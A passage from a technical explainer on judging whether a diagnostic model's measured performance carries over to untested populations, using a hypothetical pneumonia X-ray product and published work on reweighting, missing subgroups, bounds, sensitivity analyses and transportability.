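Van Amsterdam writes that stability in both measures "proves" the sites were not meaningfully different. That is too strong, because the same paper describes a prognostic case in which two changes in the spread of risks cancel out and leave the AUC unchanged, and small validation studies can miss a real change. Stability in both measures is instead a reason to ask for each site's case-mix, which would show directly whether the sites differed.

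Suppose the pneumonia company tests its software at a second hospital, where 80% of cases are again severe, and again finds a sensitivity of 89%. The regulator would learn little about clinics from this result. If the company instead chose a hospital where half the cases were severe and found a sensitivity of 80%, the result would look worse but be more useful, because it would match the sensitivity predicted from the separate figures for severe and mild cases.

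### Unequal scores between subgroups

The same reasoning applies to subgroups within one population. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best achievable score often differs between groups. Reviewers can therefore be wrong when they take a lower score in one group as a sign that the model serves that group badly, as they commonly do.

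The invented prognostic model illustrates this if we treat its two populations as subgroups, one mostly young and one mostly old. The AUC is 0.66 in the younger group and 0.59 in the older group, even though the model gives everybody the correct risk for their age. No model that uses only age can do better in the older group, so raising the AUC there would require another predictor.

Pfohl and colleagues examined several diagrams of how subgroups can differ and found none in which the best possible model was guaranteed to score equally in all groups. The diagrams do show which comparisons should be equal. If groups differ only in the distribution of their predictors, the model should do equally well on people with the same predictor values. If they differ only in how common the disease is, sensitivity and specificity should match across groups, provided the model doesn't use group membership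 as an input. If the same predictor values mean different risks in different groups, neither equality is guaranteed, and a model that ignores group membership will generally be miscalibrated for some groups.

One recommended method is to reweight the whole test population to resemble the subgroup, then compare the scores. Suppose software for detecting pneumonia caught 77% of women's cases in a hospital test, against 89% of all cases, and only 40% of the women's cases were severe. If reweighting all the cases to 40% severe also gives 77%, the difference in severity explains the gap.

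This doesn't show that the software is good enough for women. It misses 35% of mild cases in everybody, perhaps because the company trained it on too few mild cases, and better software might miss far fewer. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate errors caused by a poorly fitted model from errors no model could avoid. The explanation doesn't help the women whose pneumonia the software misses, so a 75% threshold should still apply to women.

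*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) similarly splits the performance gap between two subgroups, holding disease prevalence equal and attributing the remaining gap to how the model predicts. In a public sample of American intensive-care records, prevalence had a large effect on the gap.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups of patients on whom a model did badly, without relying on recorded categories. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the groups it found, compared with 39% to 60% across conventional ones. Differences in prevalence alone can't explain this variation, though differences in severity might explain some of it. The AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, but only one group's AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining patients.

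Even good subgroup scores can mislead, particularly when a regulator compares two products. The AUC of a pooled population also compares cases in one group with non-cases in another. Suppose product A ranks patients perfectly within each of three hospitals of equal size and prevalence, but scores everyone in the third hospital above everyone in the second, and everyone in the second above everyone in the first. Its AUC is 1 in each hospital but 0.67 overall. Product B has an AUC of 0.71 in every hospital and overall, so it scores higher than A on the pooled data despite ranking patients less well within each hospital.

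Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 methods of scoring a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs, one method had the higher AUROC on every task but the lower AUROC on some mixture of the tasks. Rescaling each method's scores to have the same distribution on every task removed all 66 reversals, though it can discard real differences in risk between groups. A regulator comparing two products should therefore ask for each product's AUROC for the target population's mix of subgroups as well as for each subgroup.

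## What can be done when a whole group is missing from the data?

The company could estimate its software's sensitivity for adults at the clinics by reweighting the hospital cases, counting each mild case three times and each severe case as half. It can't do the same for children. If we pool 1,000 cases from each place, 250 of the clinic cases are children and none of the hospital cases are, so the odds that a child's case comes from a clinic are 250 to 0. Changing the weights on adults' X-rays doesn't add any X-rays of children.

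Positivity can fail by chance or by design. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes how a small sample may lack some combinations of characteristics because few such people turned up. A larger sample would fill that gap, but not the company's, which exists by design.

Statistical software may not warn users about the problem. If age enters the weighting model as a number, the program gives extra weight to the youngest adults, who most resemble the clinics' patients, and reports an estimate for everyone. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) therefore recommends first sorting the target population into well-represented, under-represented and unrepresented groups, and using weights only for the well-represented group.

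### When the label can be dropped

Sometimes a group is missing from the evaluation data, but the data include people who match its members in every way that affects the error. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, can give readings that are too high in people with dark skin. Suppose a manufacturer tests one in the United States on volunteers of every skin tone, none of them Sri Lankan, then wants to sell it in Sri Lanka. If nationality affects the error only through skin tone, the diagram is "nationality → skin tone → error", and knowing skin tone blocks the path. The manufacturer can then leave nationality out and reweight by skin tone. This would not work if all the volunteers had pale skin, because people with darker skin would be missing from the data.

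Dropping a label therefore requires a full list of the ways in which the group's members differ, and source cases that cover those differences in combination. Such a list is hard to write for genetic predictions. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (Wang, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) reports that people of European ancestry made up 87% of participants in studies linking genetic variants to diseases and other traits, but 9% of the world's population. People of African ancestry made up 1.1% of participants and 15.5% of the population. The paper warns that the results may fit other populations poorly even after sophisticated methods are used to transfer them between ancestries.

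Age changes a chest X-ray because the chest's size and proportions change as a child grows, and because infants have a large thymus, a gland that casts a shadow near the heart and later shrinks. No adult has the chest of a two-year-old, so the company can't replace age with characteristics that its hospital cases cover.

### Answering a question about women with data on men

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, tried several ways of handling a missing group in a case where they could check the answer. They used a randomised trial of text messages about testing for sexually transmitted infections. One message offered self-sampling kits to order online, and the other offered walk-in testing. The outcome was whether a person got tested within six weeks.

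Zivich and colleagues deleted the women from the trial's data, leaving 1,016 men. They wanted to estimate how much the kits would increase testing at a clinic whose 1,000 simulated patients were 57% women. Of the men offered kits, 53% got tested, against 21% of the men offered walk-in testing, a difference of 32 percentage points. The researchers used the full trial, including the women, to check the answer.

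The effect at the clinic is an average of the effects in men and in women, but the reduced trial provides no information about women. Zivich and colleagues compared three ways to proceed.

The analyst can restrict the claim to the clinic's men, which requires only the usual assumption that men of the same age respond alike in the trial and at the clinic. But the clinic still has to decide what to send its women. If it offers kits only to men, women may miss something that would have helped them. If it offers kits to everyone and the kits put women off, fewer women will get tested.

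Another option is to drop gender and adjust only for age. This gives an answer for the whole clinic but assumes that kits help women as much as they help men of the same age. That assumption is hard to defend if the analyst listed gender because it seemed likely to matter.

The third option is to add an external model of the missing group, which Zivich and colleagues call model synthesis. The analyst starts with the rates fitted to men and adjusts them for women using two numbers from outside the trial, one for the rate of testing after the walk-in message and one for the effect of the kits. The analyst gives each number a range of plausible values, draws from the ranges thousands of times and recalculates the answer each time. The spread of the answers then reflects both uncertainty about women and chance in who joined the trial.

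For example, in the full trial the kits multiplied the odds of getting tested by a factor about half as large in women as in men. If we apply the full trial's shifts to the men's raw rates, ignoring age, 23% of women would get tested after the walk-in message and 39% after the offer of kits. The estimated effect is 16 points in women and about 23 points across the clinic, compared with 32 points in men.

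Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, splits the error from a missing group into the share of the target population left out and how much leaving them out changes the effect. Here 57% of the clinic is missing and the effect differs by 16 points, so using the men's figure for everyone gives an error of about 9 points. If the missing group were 2% of the clinic, the error would be about a third of a point. An overall figure can therefore be nearly right even when it is badly wrong for a small missing group.

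### Assuming a difference of zero

Zivich and colleagues then simulated the problem 2,000 times, with a clinic that was two-thirds women and a true effect of 21.7 points. The table gives results for the method that models the outcome directly. The accurate outside knowledge came from a second simulated trial that included women, and the wrong knowledge was the same numbers with their signs reversed.

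| Approach | Average error (points) | Average width of 95% interval (points) | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's result used for the whole clinic | +10.6 | 11 | 4% |
| Gender dropped | +10.6 | 11 | 4% |
| External model, women's difference fixed at zero | +10.5 | 11 | 4% |
| External model, wide range centred on zero | +7.8 | 43 | 100% |
| External model, accurate knowledge | −0.2 | 17 | 98% |
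| External model, wrong knowledge | +20.5 | 16 | 0% |

The first three rows are almost identical because they rest on the same assumption. Zivich and colleagues argue that restricting the population and dropping the variable are both special cases of model synthesis in which the external model always contributes zero. An analyst who refuses to model women because too little is known about them, and then uses the men's figure, is in effect claiming to know that women don't differ from men. Zivich and colleagues think people miss this because they assume a more complicated method must make stronger assumptions.

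That is a fair criticism of dropping gender. It applies to restricting the claim only if somebody then uses the men's result for the whole clinic, as the simulation did. If the claim is limited to men and readers understand that, it requires no assumption about women.

The bottom row is a reason for caution about external models, because wrong knowledge roughly doubled the error but gave an interval about as narrow as accurate knowledge did. A reviewer who saw only the two results could not tell which to trust, so the company would have to show where its outside figures came from. The wide range centred on zero was safer because its interval always contained the true effect, but at 43 points wide, it gave little information about the effect's size.

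The results on the real trial data followed the same pattern. With accurate outside knowledge, the estimate nearly matched the full trial's, though with a wider interval. But Zivich and colleagues had taken that knowledge from the full trial, including the women they had deleted, which can't be done when a group is actually missing from the data.

### Extrapolating along a continuous variable

Unlike gender, age is continuous, so a company with data only on adults can fit a curve of performance against age and extend it to children. The company can check how well the curve fits the ages in its data, but it has to assume the curve's shape beyond them.

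Zivich, Shook-Sa and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for Missing Data in Public Health Research*, wanted to estimate the average systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) for everyone aged 2 to 17. They used a national American survey that measured blood pressure only in participants aged 8 and over, but about a third of those aged 2 to 17 were under 8.

The children who had blood pressure readings averaged 104.7 mm Hg. When the researchers fitted a straight line to ages 8 to 17 and extended it to the younger children, the average for the whole group fell to 101.6. When they instead filled in the younger children from published blood pressures of American children of the same age, gender and height, it fell to 100.5. These two averages are close because both include the same older children. Working backwards from them gives an average for the under-eights of about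 96 with the straight line and about 92 with the published figures.

The published figures also covered ages 8 to 17, so Zivich and colleagues could compare them with the survey at those ages. The two agreed reasonably well, apart from a small discrepancy at ages 15 to 17. This is some reason to trust the published figures, but it doesn't test them for children under 8.

In *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when the curve changes shape beyond the range of the data. Their simulated trials of HIV treatment enrolled only patients with at most 300 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood, while the target population included patients with higher counts. Within the trials, the benefit of treatment rose linearly with the patient's starting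 count.

In one scenario the line continued above 300, and extrapolation was off by about 1%, with 95% of its intervals containing the true effect. In the other, the benefit levelled off above 300 and fell above 800. Extrapolation overestimated the average effect by 22%, and only 7% of its intervals contained the true effect. The trial data followed a straight line in both scenarios, so a good fit within the trial would not have shown whether extrapolation was accurate.

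More elaborate statistics don't solve this. *Comparing the Performance of Estimators for Transporting Trial Treatment Effects* (Tai and Lin, November 2026) reports simulations of seven estimators, including doubly robust ones. When the relationship stayed linear, outcome modelling and the doubly robust methods had little bias, even for an excluded group. But all seven estimators were substantially biased when the trial excluded a group and the relationship became nonlinear outside the trial's range. Double robustness doesn't help here because neither of its two models has data on the missing group.

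### Where outside knowledge comes from

Zivich and colleagues list possible sources of information about a missing group: trials in other settings, observational studies, treatments that work in a similar way, studies of how drugs move through the body, animal experiments and panels of experts. They used some of these in a real comparison of two HIV drugs against one. The trial included 276 women with starting CD4 counts from 124 to 771. The target population was a large cohort of American women with HIV, whose counts ran from 0 to 1,972, and about 29% of them fell outside the trial's range.

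Extrapolation gave an estimated average gain of 51 cells from the second drug, with an interval from a loss of 47 to a gain of 150. Zivich and colleagues then turned to earlier drug studies, which gave no reason to expect two drugs to do worse than one. They therefore assumed that, outside the trial's range, the second drug would cause a loss of at most 20 cells and a gain of at most 150 for women with very low counts and 100 for women with very high ones. Under these limits, the average gain was between 50 and 94 cells, or between 23 and 120 after allowing for sampling error. This range is narrower than the extrapolation's because the drug studies ruled out large harms that the fitted curve could not.

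A developer of diagnostic software has comparable sources of evidence. Engineers can X-ray a phantom, an object built to absorb X-rays much as a body does. Imaging a child-sized phantom can show whether a clinic's machine produces a clear image at the low doses used for children, but not whether the software recognises pneumonia in a child. Physiology can suggest the direction of an error, but seldom its size. For example, software might mistake an infant's thymus for consolidation, which would lower its specificity.

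Studies of related products do provide numbers. If several adult-trained programs have been tested on both adults and children, the company can use the differences in performance between the two groups as a range for its own software. This is the most useful evidence of the three, though a product trained on different images may fail in different ways. Most of the studies that Laborie and colleagues collected found that performance was worse in children, so a range centred on zero would be too optimistic.

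Where studies are lacking, the company can ask experts for ranges rather than single guesses and record their reasons. Zivich and colleagues also suggest splitting the unknown quantity into steps. For the text messages, the steps might be whether a woman reads the message and whether she then orders a kit or travels to a clinic. For the software, they might be whether a child's pneumonia casts a visible shadow and whether the software flags a shadow of that size. Radiologists know a good deal about shadows in children, and the company can study how its software responds to shadows of different sizes.

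### Synthetic cases

A company that lacks X-rays of children might generate synthetic ones. Synthetic cases are samples from an external model, so their value depends on how much information that model contains about the missing group.

The blood pressure study in effect used synthetic children, since the researchers drew a random reading for each child under eight from the published distributions. These draws were informative because the distributions were based on measurements of real young children. If the researchers had instead drawn a million readings for six-year-olds from the straight line fitted to older children, the average would have been extremely precise, but it would only have reflected the assumption that the line also holds for six-year-olds.

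Synthetic images can have the same problem even when they look realistic. Suppose the company trains an image generator on its adult X-rays and uses it to produce images of children. The images will probably show small adults with adult pneumonia. The software may do well on them because it learned to recognise pneumonia in adults, so a high score would be weak evidence about real children. Generating more images would narrow the confidence interval without making that evidence stronger.

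If the generator learned from real X-rays of children at another hospital, its images contain information about children. But the company should explain why it didn't test the software on the real X-rays. It may have a good reason, such as privacy rules that prevent the hospital from sharing them.

Synthetic cases are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. If shrinking adult X-rays to the size of a child's chest makes the software miss many more cases, the company has found a problem without using any children's X-rays. If sensitivity stays the same, the company has learned that size alone does little harm, but other differences between children and adults remain untested.

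### What a few labelled cases add

*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) studies how many labelled cases a learner needs from a new population when it already has plenty of source data. Its method builds many candidate predictors from the mechanisms found in the source data, then uses the new population's labelled cases to choose among them.

In one experiment, the source data contained simple arithmetic operations, such as taking the larger of two numbers or the remainder after division. The target task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which a learner can do by chaining those operations. With about 20 worked examples from the target, the method did almost as well as one given the operations to reuse in advance. A learner that used only target examples still did worse after 1,000 of them.

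In another experiment, the last step of the target task was a multiplication absent from the source data. The method then did no better than learning from the target examples alone, and pooling source and target data did worse. A few cases from the new population are enough when it recombines familiar mechanisms, but a new mechanism has to be learned from that population's data. These tasks are artificial, and the theory assumes positivity, so it covers populations whose mechanisms are arranged differently but not kinds of people the source never contained.

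Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out how many labelled target cases are needed to choose between two linear regression models. Their example is predicting skin cancer in a population whose skin tones differ from those in the source data. The analyst knows that the causes of the cancer predict it equally well in both populations, but isn't sure about one of the symptoms. One model uses only the causes and the other adds the symptom. The number of labelled target cases needed to choose between them is inversely proportional to the difference in their errors. With fewer cases, no algorithm can choose reliably, even with unlimited source data.

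A regulator needs to measure a finished model, not train one. Twenty labelled cases measure sensitivity only roughly, but they can show that an assumption is wrong. If an external model projects a sensitivity of 80% and the software catches only 8 of the 20, the projection is almost certainly wrong, because a result that poor would occur only about once in 10,000 tries if the projection were correct.

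Unlabelled cases from the same group can make performance estimates more accurate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs several models on the same cases and assumes that the scores of people with and without the condition follow two different distributions. The unlabelled cases help to estimate the shapes of the distributions, and the labelled cases identify which one belongs to people with the condition. With 20 to 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, the method's estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled cases alone. The method assumes that both sets come from the same population, so a company could not use it to combine labelled adults with unlabelled children.

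### The clinics' children

The pneumonia company could restrict its claim to adults, which requires no assumption about children. Clinic staff would then need another way to read children's X-rays, and the company would have to make the limit clear enough that staff don't use the software on children.

The evidence on other software trained on adults counts against dropping age. Extending a curve fitted to adults down to children is hardly better, because adults of 30 and 80 differ through ageing and illness, whereas a toddler and a teenager differ mostly through growth.

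An external model would let the company state what it believes about children of each age and how unsure it is. A sixteen-year-old's chest is much like an adult's, so the company could reasonably assume a small difference in performance from young adults. For infants it would need a much wider range, based on studies of similar products and on what radiologists know about infants' lungs. If the range is too wide to support approval, as it may be, the company has to collect labelled X-rays of children from the clinics. It should recruit most heavily among the youngest, where the range is widest, and fix its projection for each age before it sees the results, so that the new cases test the external model.

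## How wide is the range of possible answers when the assumptions are doubted?

A reviewer who distrusts the company's external model of children can start by assuming nothing about them. Adults make up 75% of the clinics' pneumonia cases, and reweighting by severity put the software's sensitivity for them at 77%. If c is its sensitivity in children, in per cent, the overall sensitivity is:

0.75 × 77 + 0.25 × c

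The percentage of children's cases that the software catches, c, must lie between 0 and 100, so the overall figure lies between 57.75% and 82.75%. These limits are called bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data and assumptions allow.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the general rule that, without assumptions about the missing data, the interval for a proportion is as wide as the share of the population that nobody observed. Children are 25% of the cases here, so the interval is 25 points wide. If infants, with 2% of the cases, were the only missing group, and the software caught 90% of all other cases, the share it caught overall would lie between 88.2% and 90.2%.

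For the infants, the interval would still run from 0 to 100%. A regulator can therefore have useful bounds on the average for all patients at the clinics but none for a group missing from the data, and so has good reason to ask whether a claim is about that average or about each group.

Testing more adults would not narrow the interval, because the data would still be missing children, which economists call an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts an early objection to bounds. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis for surveys in which some people don't respond, but Cochran later played it down because the errors it allowed were too large to be useful.

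The objection has some merit. According to Dominitz and Manski, recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2%, so an assumption-free interval for a candidate's support would be more than 98 percentage points wide. Manski responds that researchers who get a wide interval should accept that they can't draw the conclusion they wanted. The clinics' interval is informative only because most of the cases are adults.

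### Adding an assumption

Stronger assumptions give narrower intervals that fewer people will believe, a trade-off that Manski calls "The Law of Decreasing Credibility". Dominitz and Manski suggest starting with minimal assumptions and strengthening them step by step, or starting with strong ones and weakening them. Either way, readers can see which assumption produces which conclusion.

One kind of assumption limits how much people absent from the data can differ from those observed. The software misses 23% of adult cases. If its miss rate for children is between half and twice that, it would miss between 11.5% and 46% of children's cases.

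| Assumption about children | Sensitivity, children | Sensitivity, overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 57.75% to 82.75% |
| Miss rate between half and twice the adults' | 54% to 88.5% | 71.25% to 79.9% |
| Miss rate between the adults' and twice the adults' | 54% to 77% | 71.25% to 77% |
| Same miss rate as adults | 77% | 77% |

The third row assumes that performance is no better in children than in adults, which is consistent with most of the studies that Laborie and colleagues collected. This assumption lowers the top of the interval but not the bottom, so the overall range still straddles the 75% threshold. Only the last row gives a clear pass, but without evidence that children resemble adults, relying on it would be what Manski calls "wishful extrapolation".

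Another kind of assumption, smoothness, limits how fast performance can change. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) studies how to evaluate a new decision rule using data gathered under an old one. For people the data don't cover, it first uses the lowest possible outcome for one bound and the highest for the other, then narrows the bounds by assuming smoothness.

For the pneumonia software, smoothness might mean that sensitivity changes by at most 3 points for each year of age. If it is 77% at age 18, it lies between 71% and 83% at 16, between 59% and 95% at 12, and between 29% and 100% at 2. The interval is narrow close to the adult data and, rightly, so wide for toddlers that it is nearly useless. But the adult data can't supply the 3-point limit, so it has to come from another source.

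### Tipping points

Reviewers who can't agree on a range for children can instead calculate how badly the software would have to do for the claim to fail. The overall figure drops below 75% when c is below 69%, because 0.75 × 77 + 0.25 × 69 = 75. At that point the software misses 31% of children's cases, about 1.35 times the miss rate for adults.

A reviewer then has to judge only whether a figure below 69% is plausible, and it clearly is. The commercial adult software tested on children had a sensitivity of 67% or 86%, on either side of the tipping point, depending on which children and findings counted. But it was a different product, designed to detect other findings, so this evidence doesn't settle the overall claim.

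*Combining BART and Principal Stratification to estimate the effect of intermediate variables* (2024) reports tipping points for a real transported result, the effect of family planning on women's employment. The paper considers an unrecorded trait that changes the effect and is more common in the target population than in the study, even among women whose recorded characteristics match. It measures this difference as the ratio of the trait's prevalence in the two populations. The ratio would have to exceed about 2 in Nigeria, or 1.4 in Senegal, before the lower end of the interval for the effect could fall below zero.

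The paper concludes that only substantial unobserved differences would reverse its findings. This conclusion is more convincing for Nigeria than for Senegal, since a trait found in 20% of one population and 28% of another already has a ratio of 1.4. To reverse the findings, such a trait would also have to change the effect strongly, because the calculation is based on the worst case.

A regulator may still have to decide when the interval straddles the threshold. Dominitz and Manski describe two rules for this case. Maximin chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest.

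Suppose the harm from approving bad software is proportional to how far it falls below 75%, and the benefit lost by refusing good software is proportional to how far it exceeds 75%. Under the half-to-twice assumption, approving the overall claim could be wrong by up to 3.75 points and refusing it by up to 4.9. Minimax regret therefore favors approval, while maximin favors refusal because refusal leaves patients no worse off than before. For children alone, approval could be wrong by up to 21 points and refusal by up to 13.5, so both rules favor refusal. If a missed case matters more than a forgone benefit, minimax regret may favor refusing the overall claim too.

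### Tilting the outcomes

Estimates for adults also rest on an assumption nobody has tested. Projecting a model's error usually requires conditional transportability. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, who recommend a sensitivity analysis for this assumption, do it with a model called an exponential tilt. With f for the distribution of the outcome y among people with characteristics x, the model is:

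f(y | x, target) ∝ e^(η × q(y)) × f(y | x, source)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and q is any increasing function that the analyst chooses. η (eta) sets the strength of the tilt. For a yes-or-no outcome with q(y) = y, the formula multiplies everybody's odds of the outcome by e^η. An η of zero leaves the odds unchanged, which is the conditional transportability assumption. A positive η makes the outcome more common in the target than expected from the recorded characteristics.

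Suppose one kind of person has a 20% risk in the source, and the model correctly predicts 20%. The average squared error for these people is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If η is 0.69, the odds double and their risk in the target becomes 33%. The prediction is still 20%, so the error rises to 0.24. The analyst repeats this for every kind of person, averages over the target population, and plots the result against η.

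Unlabelled data from the target population cannot identify η, but outside knowledge of how common the outcome is there can limit it. The tilted risks imply an overall outcome rate for each value of η, so a plausible range of rates gives a plausible range of η.

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh demonstrate this on a study of heart surgery that combined a randomised trial with a group of patients who had declined to be randomised. They used half of the 430 surgery patients in that group to build a model of the risk of death within ten years, and the other half as the source. The target was the 337 patients who had surgery in the trial. In the group outside the trial, 18.6% died within ten years. They let the target's rate vary from half to double that figure, which gave values of η from −0.95 to 1.25. These multiply the odds of death by 0.39 to 3.5. The model's Brier score, its average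 squared error, then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. At the upper end, the model would do worse than one that gave everybody a 50% risk, which would score 0.25.

Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues extend the tilt to sensitivity. In the earlier invented example, the risk was 50% among the 100 people flagged and 5% among the other 900, which gave an estimated sensitivity of 53%. Doubling everyone's odds of disease raises the two risks to 67% and 9.5%. The expected number of cases grows from 95 to about 152, most of them now among the unflagged, so sensitivity falls to 44%. Halving the odds raises sensitivity to 59%. If a health ministry knew that 15% of these people had the disease, the analyst would choose the doubled odds.

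Their lung cancer example shows why this check matters even when several methods agree. In two American screening trials, their risk model had a sensitivity of 61%. For all American adults who met one trial's entry criteria, three projection methods gave 83% or 84%, while specificity fell from 67% to about 41%. The choice of method mattered little, but all three methods assume that η is zero, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

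*Transporting causal effects from a randomized trial without "transportability"* (2024) uses a similar tilt for the effects of political advertisements in American elections and notes that analysts first used the model for other problems, such as unmeasured confounding.

A single η moves everyone's odds in the same direction by the same factor. If the target risk is higher than expected among older patients and lower among younger ones, and the two differences cancel, the overall rate will match the prediction. The analyst will then conclude that η is zero, although conditional transportability fails in both age groups. The method also needs positivity because it tilts risks measured in the source, so it cannot be used for the clinics' children, who have no source cases.

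### The worst case over every causal model that fits

A selection diagram can also give bounds. The company's diagram shows that the X-ray machines may differ, and the software catches 70% of mild adult cases on new machines but 50% on old ones. If nobody knows which machines the clinics own, sensitivity for adults could be anywhere from 68%, if all are old, to 80%, if all are new (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70). The software passes for adults as long as fewer than about 42% of the mild cases come from old machines, and a survey of the clinics' equipment would show whether that is the case.

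The uncertainty about adults also moves the tipping point for children.

| Sensitivity, adults | Sensitivity needed in children for 75% overall |
|---|---|
| 68% (all old machines) | 96% |
| 74% (half of mild cases on old machines) | 78% |
| 77% (a quarter of mild cases on old machines) | 69% |
| 80% (all new machines) | 60% |

Finding out about the machines could therefore do almost as much for the overall claim as a fairly good study of children.

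Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They look for the set of causal models in which the classifier does worst in the target, among all sets that reproduce the source data and obey the selection diagram. A quantity is partially transportable if the data and the diagram bound its value without determining it.

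Their main example is artificial. An outcome occurs when an odd number of ten yes-or-no causes are present, except that a hidden factor, which 20% of people have, reverses the result. A marker tracks the hidden factor closely in two source populations but is no better than chance in the target population. A symptom copies the outcome in 90% of people and the marker in the rest. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers, and its last column shows the worst case that the method found.

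| What the classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target | Worst target that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and marker | 1% | 4% | 49% | about 90% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Symptom only | 3% | 5% | 4% | about 5% |

A developer relying on the source results would probably choose the first classifier, which is useless in the target and, in the worst case, much worse than guessing, because the diagram allows the marker's association with the outcome to reverse. A developer who trusted causes more than symptoms would choose the second and accept an error at least four times as high as necessary. The third is nearly as good as the first in the sources and stays good elsewhere because, under the diagram, the way the symptom arises doesn't change. The source results alone would not have justified choosing it.

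There are infinitely many causal models to search, but when variables have few possible values, each model can be described by what share of people belongs to each of a finite number of types. With one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no outcome, a person's outcome can be always yes, always no, the same as the input, or its opposite. These four responses combine with the two possible inputs to make eight types. The shares in each source must reproduce that source's data. If the diagram has no selection node on a variable, the way people respond at that variable must have the same distribution in source and target. A computer then finds the shares that meet these constraints and give the highest error.

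Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example with two sources, one sharing the target's mechanism for the outcome and the other sharing its mechanism for the input. A classifier with errors of 11% and 6% in the sources could have an error of up to 18% in the target. For larger problems, they search for this upper limit using neural networks structured to follow the causal diagram.

They also tried the method on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit was five or more. They coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed this agreement to change in the target. A classifier trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error of about 95%, because it had learned to rely on colour. Two training methods designed to cope with changing populations had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%.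 The figure was 25% for a classifier given only grey images, and also for one that the researchers trained repeatedly against the worst case. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because only their method was given the diagram.

Better analysis alone cannot tighten bounds of this kind. For a small diagram where transport is impossible, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that every value in the interval is the true answer in some world that fits the data and the diagram, so narrowing the interval requires another assumption or a different kind of data. Even wide bounds can settle a choice between options. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* uses them to rule out treatments before trying any on the target population, since a treatment can't be the best choice if its highest possible result is below another's lowest.

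The guarantee depends on the diagram being correct. If the symptom also arose differently in the target, the classifier that uses it could fail as badly as the first one, and the 5% figure would be wrong without warning. Jalaldoust and colleagues also assume positivity throughout, so their method does not replace the assumption-free interval for the clinics' children.

### Guarantees within a distance

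Some computer scientists avoid causal assumptions by guaranteeing a model's performance in every population within a chosen statistical distance of the source. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The calculation needs only the average and variance of the model's loss in the source, so a regulator could do it without access to the model's internal workings.

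*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average change that would turn one population's data into the other's. In the Hellinger paper's synthetic comparison, two earlier Wasserstein-based guarantees became loose as models grew more complex, and one soon became meaningless as the populations moved apart.

These guarantees suit changes that nobody can describe in advance, such as a little extra noise in next year's images, but they work badly for a named group. Suppose the clinics' adult cases are exactly like the company's reweighted hospital cases, and the children are unlike any adult. The Hellinger distance between the clinics' cases as a whole and the adult cases is then about 0.37. At that distance, a test that catches 77% of cases in the source could have a sensitivity as low as 27%. Arithmetic on the share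 of children gave a minimum of 57.75% without assuming anything about them. The distance guarantee is much weaker because it also covers populations in which the adults have changed. For the children alone, the Hellinger distance is 1 and the guaranteed sensitivity is zero.

The Wasserstein distance doesn't require overlap, so the company could compute how far children's X-rays are from adults', pixel by pixel. But a small, faint shadow changes few pixels and may be the only visible difference between a healthy lung and one with pneumonia, while a brighter exposure changes every pixel and may not matter. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* acknowledges that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated changes.

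## How well have predictions about untested populations held up?

Nobody can check the pneumonia company's projections without outcomes from the clinics. But researchers have sometimes collected outcomes in a second population, so we can see how often similar inferences would have been right.

### One experiment at many sites

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies at 65 sites from two replication projects, in which many laboratories ran the same experiments on their own participants. Because the procedure was the same everywhere, differences in results between sites must come mostly from the people, their surroundings or chance. The researchers asked whether adjusting one site's participants to match another's measured characteristics would reproduce the other site's result.

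Adjusting for recorded characteristics usually didn't eliminate the gap between sites. If conditional transportability had held, only chance differences would have remained, but a substantial part of the gap remained. People with the same recorded characteristics responded differently in different places.

Jin and colleagues also found that the measured differences between sites could often put a limit on the size of the unexplained difference, but only when they divided each by how much the quantity in question varies from person to person. They explain this with a model in which two sites differ because of many small, unrelated influences, so measured and unmeasured characteristics tend to shift by similar amounts. In a sensitivity analysis, the measured differences would give analysts a number to start from when deciding how badly an assumption might fail.

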